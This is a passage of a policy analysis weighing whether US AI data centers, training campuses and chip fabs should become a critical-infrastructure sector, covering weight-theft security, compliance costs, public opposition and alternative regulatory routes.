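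Site security matters more against chip theft, insiders who copy files, and eavesdropping on machines' sound or power use. Owners already have good reason to guard their chips, since a single rack can cost millions of dollars. They seem to have less reason to defend against a foreign intelligence service that wants model weights.

The United States has so far produced more plans than rules on security standards for AI data centers. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use, but the standards did not yet exist in June 2026, according to the American Security Project. Congress also ordered a Pentagon study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure behind them. Cloud services that run federal AI systems must already meet physical security requirements under the FedRAMP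 program, but a developer's training campus that does no federal work does not have to.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced on October 22, 2026, deals directly with model theft. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them. The bill would probably help companies that want to cooperate, but it wouldn't change the incentives of a company that has decided the protection isn't worth the money.

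Maksimov cites a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, which found that the research needed to build data centers secure against the most sophisticated attacks was still underdeveloped. A regulator today could require fewer copies of the weights, two-person approval for access and independent tests, but it couldn't sensibly require technology that no one sells.

### Compliance costs, favors and public opposition

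Compliance costs are easiest to defend at the biggest sites, where a security plan and an outside review would cost very little compared with the chips. The burden is heavier for a small colocation company, and existing duties overlap. CyberScoop reported that GAO examined 117 federal cybersecurity reporting rules and found that 80 duplicated at least one other. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, supports enforceable minimum standards but suggests lighter tiers and subsidized technical help for small firms.

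Some supporters of designation also worry about heavy rules. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary for security professionals, warns against a "compliance ceiling", where companies do what the checklist requires and then stop. Detailed technical rules carry this risk, but it is smaller under a standard like CIP-014, which requires the owner to explain its own plan to an outsider.

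The more serious objection is that designation could become a favor to the industry, because two of the powers proposed with it would not protect buildings from sabotage. Maksimov would let the sector's lead agency coordinate powers and financing to speed up construction, for example through faster permits. The American Security Project suggests another route, a bill (H.R. 5927) that would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI infrastructure projects. That law lets presidents direct industry to meet national defense needs.

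People can also use an official label in unintended ways. In March 2020, CISA issued advisory guidelines on which workers counted as critical during the pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, some business leaders treated the guidelines as authority to stay open despite state and local closure orders, and some states wrote them into their own rules.

Data center companies could use the "critical infrastructure" label against local opposition. OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank have formed a lobbying group whose first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centers (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*). The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* describes the delays that local moratoria might cause as the consequences of "blocking critical infrastructure".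 The phrase has no legal force in a US zoning dispute, but it makes a council that refuses a permit seem to be endangering the country.

The industry is unpopular enough for this to matter. In an Economist/YouGov poll published on August 25, 2026, 61% of Americans opposed a data center in their community, and 47% thought new ones harmed the country, against 24% who thought they helped, according to the Israeli business daily Globes (*אמריקה רוצה AI אבל אף אחד לא רוצה חוות שרתים בחצר האחורית*). New York adopted the first statewide moratorium in July. In one week in September, the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals, a consultant told ITPro (*‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’*). In November, environmentalists accused Congress of helping gas-powered data centers with a bipartisan permitting bill (Chow, 2026, *Congress’s Permitting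 Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center*).

Most opponents of local data centers object for reasons other than security or AI itself. *In defense of data centers* (Lind, 2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which half of opponents mentioned water, energy or the environment, and only 4% said they feared or distrusted AI. A security rule wouldn't address these complaints, but it needn't make them worse. It could do so if the same status also brought faster permits or electricity, or harsher protest laws. A government that wants to give the industry those benefits should propose them openly and separately.

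The table shows how well each of the argument's four steps would hold if the US gave these sites the kind of sector status proposed in the two reports but added no binding rules.

| Site | Would its loss do grave harm? | Does the owner protect it too little? | Would sector status add protection? | Are the costs acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation data center serving hospitals and banks | Yes, within minutes | Probably, because much of the loss falls on others | A little: advice and warnings, or nothing if only AI sites over 100 megawatts qualify | Yes, if small firms get help |
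| Cloud region running AI models | Yes, and more as AI takes over daily work | Partly; many customers skimp on second regions | Very little, because large providers already have expert staff and contacts in government | Yes |
| AI training campus used by one developer | Not through an outage; possibly through theft | Not against outages; probably against foreign spies | Very little against theft | Doubtful, if faster permits come with the status |
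| Leading-edge fab | Yes, after weeks or months, and largely abroad | Unclear; it guards its secrets, but others bear much of a shortage | Very little | Yes, if duties stay light |

None of the four sites clearly passes all four tests. The colocation data center comes closest, but the American Security Project's threshold would exclude it. For all of them, the weak step in the argument is the claim that designation brings protection. This weakness applies to sector status in particular, and other forms of government action might protect the sites better.

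### Alternatives to a new sector

A new sector would give one agency clear responsibility, but its boundary would be hard to draw. Under Maksimov's definition, a leading-edge fab would belong to the AI sector even if most of its chips went into phones. A sector limited to data centers would be easier to define.

**Widening an existing sector** is faster. According to Hayden, CISA's director can use ANCHOR-CI, the council system created in July, to add individual companies to existing sectors. CyberScoop reported that CISA was also working on an information sharing center for AI in February 2026. At an event covered in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that AI itself is a capability, while the data centers and communications behind it are "probably critical". He wants the agency to focus on the "crown jewels",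 the specific systems whose loss would do the most damage, and stop treating whole industries as critical.

Officials already work with these companies without a new sector. *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 created a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. On December 2, the government said it was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers with infrastructure providers to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (The Blaze, *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems*, 2026). These arrangements weaken the case for a new sector if the aim is cooperation, but they do not require companies to secure their sites.

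**Binding rules for the most important sites** are the best-supported option, though the evidence is modest. The European Commission weighed a similar choice in a 2020 impact assessment, with options ranging from non-legislative measures to new requirements on critical entities with a stronger EU role, and lawmakers eventually adopted binding duties. American rules could use the method in CIP-014. An owner would assess who would be hurt if a site failed, an independent expert would check the assessment, and only sites whose failure would have serious consequences would need a security plan. This would cover a small building that houses hospital systems but probably exempt a huge campus from duties about outages. The main obstacle is political. The Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy emphasizes cutting compliance burdens, so a new security regulator for data centers looks unlikely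 in the near term.

In September 2026, members of both parties proposed protecting biotechnology as critical infrastructure without creating a new sector. According to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026), one bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a work plan. The department would identify the relevant companies, tell them which existing sectors cover them, get them onto the right councils and update its strategic plans by September 30, 2027. Within two years of that update, it would have to check whether any critical areas remained unprotected.

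A data center version would establish which sector a colocation company belongs to, which nobody can say with confidence today, and would replace sector plans written before the AI boom. The follow-up evaluation would be just as useful, because American agencies have rarely measured results. Like the original, the bill would not add any physical security. It would still be a sensible first step while Congress decides whether to write binding rules, and it is cheap enough to try even if the benefits are small.

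The companion biotechnology bill is more relevant to training campuses. It would have the department treat systems that hold genetic data as critical infrastructure and consult the industry on security protocols for them. These systems need protection because the data is sensitive, so a theft would matter even if every machine kept running. Congress could treat systems that hold the most capable models' weights the same way, whether the weights are on the campus, in a rented hall or in a backup copy in another state. Developers could then reduce their obligations by storing fewer copies.
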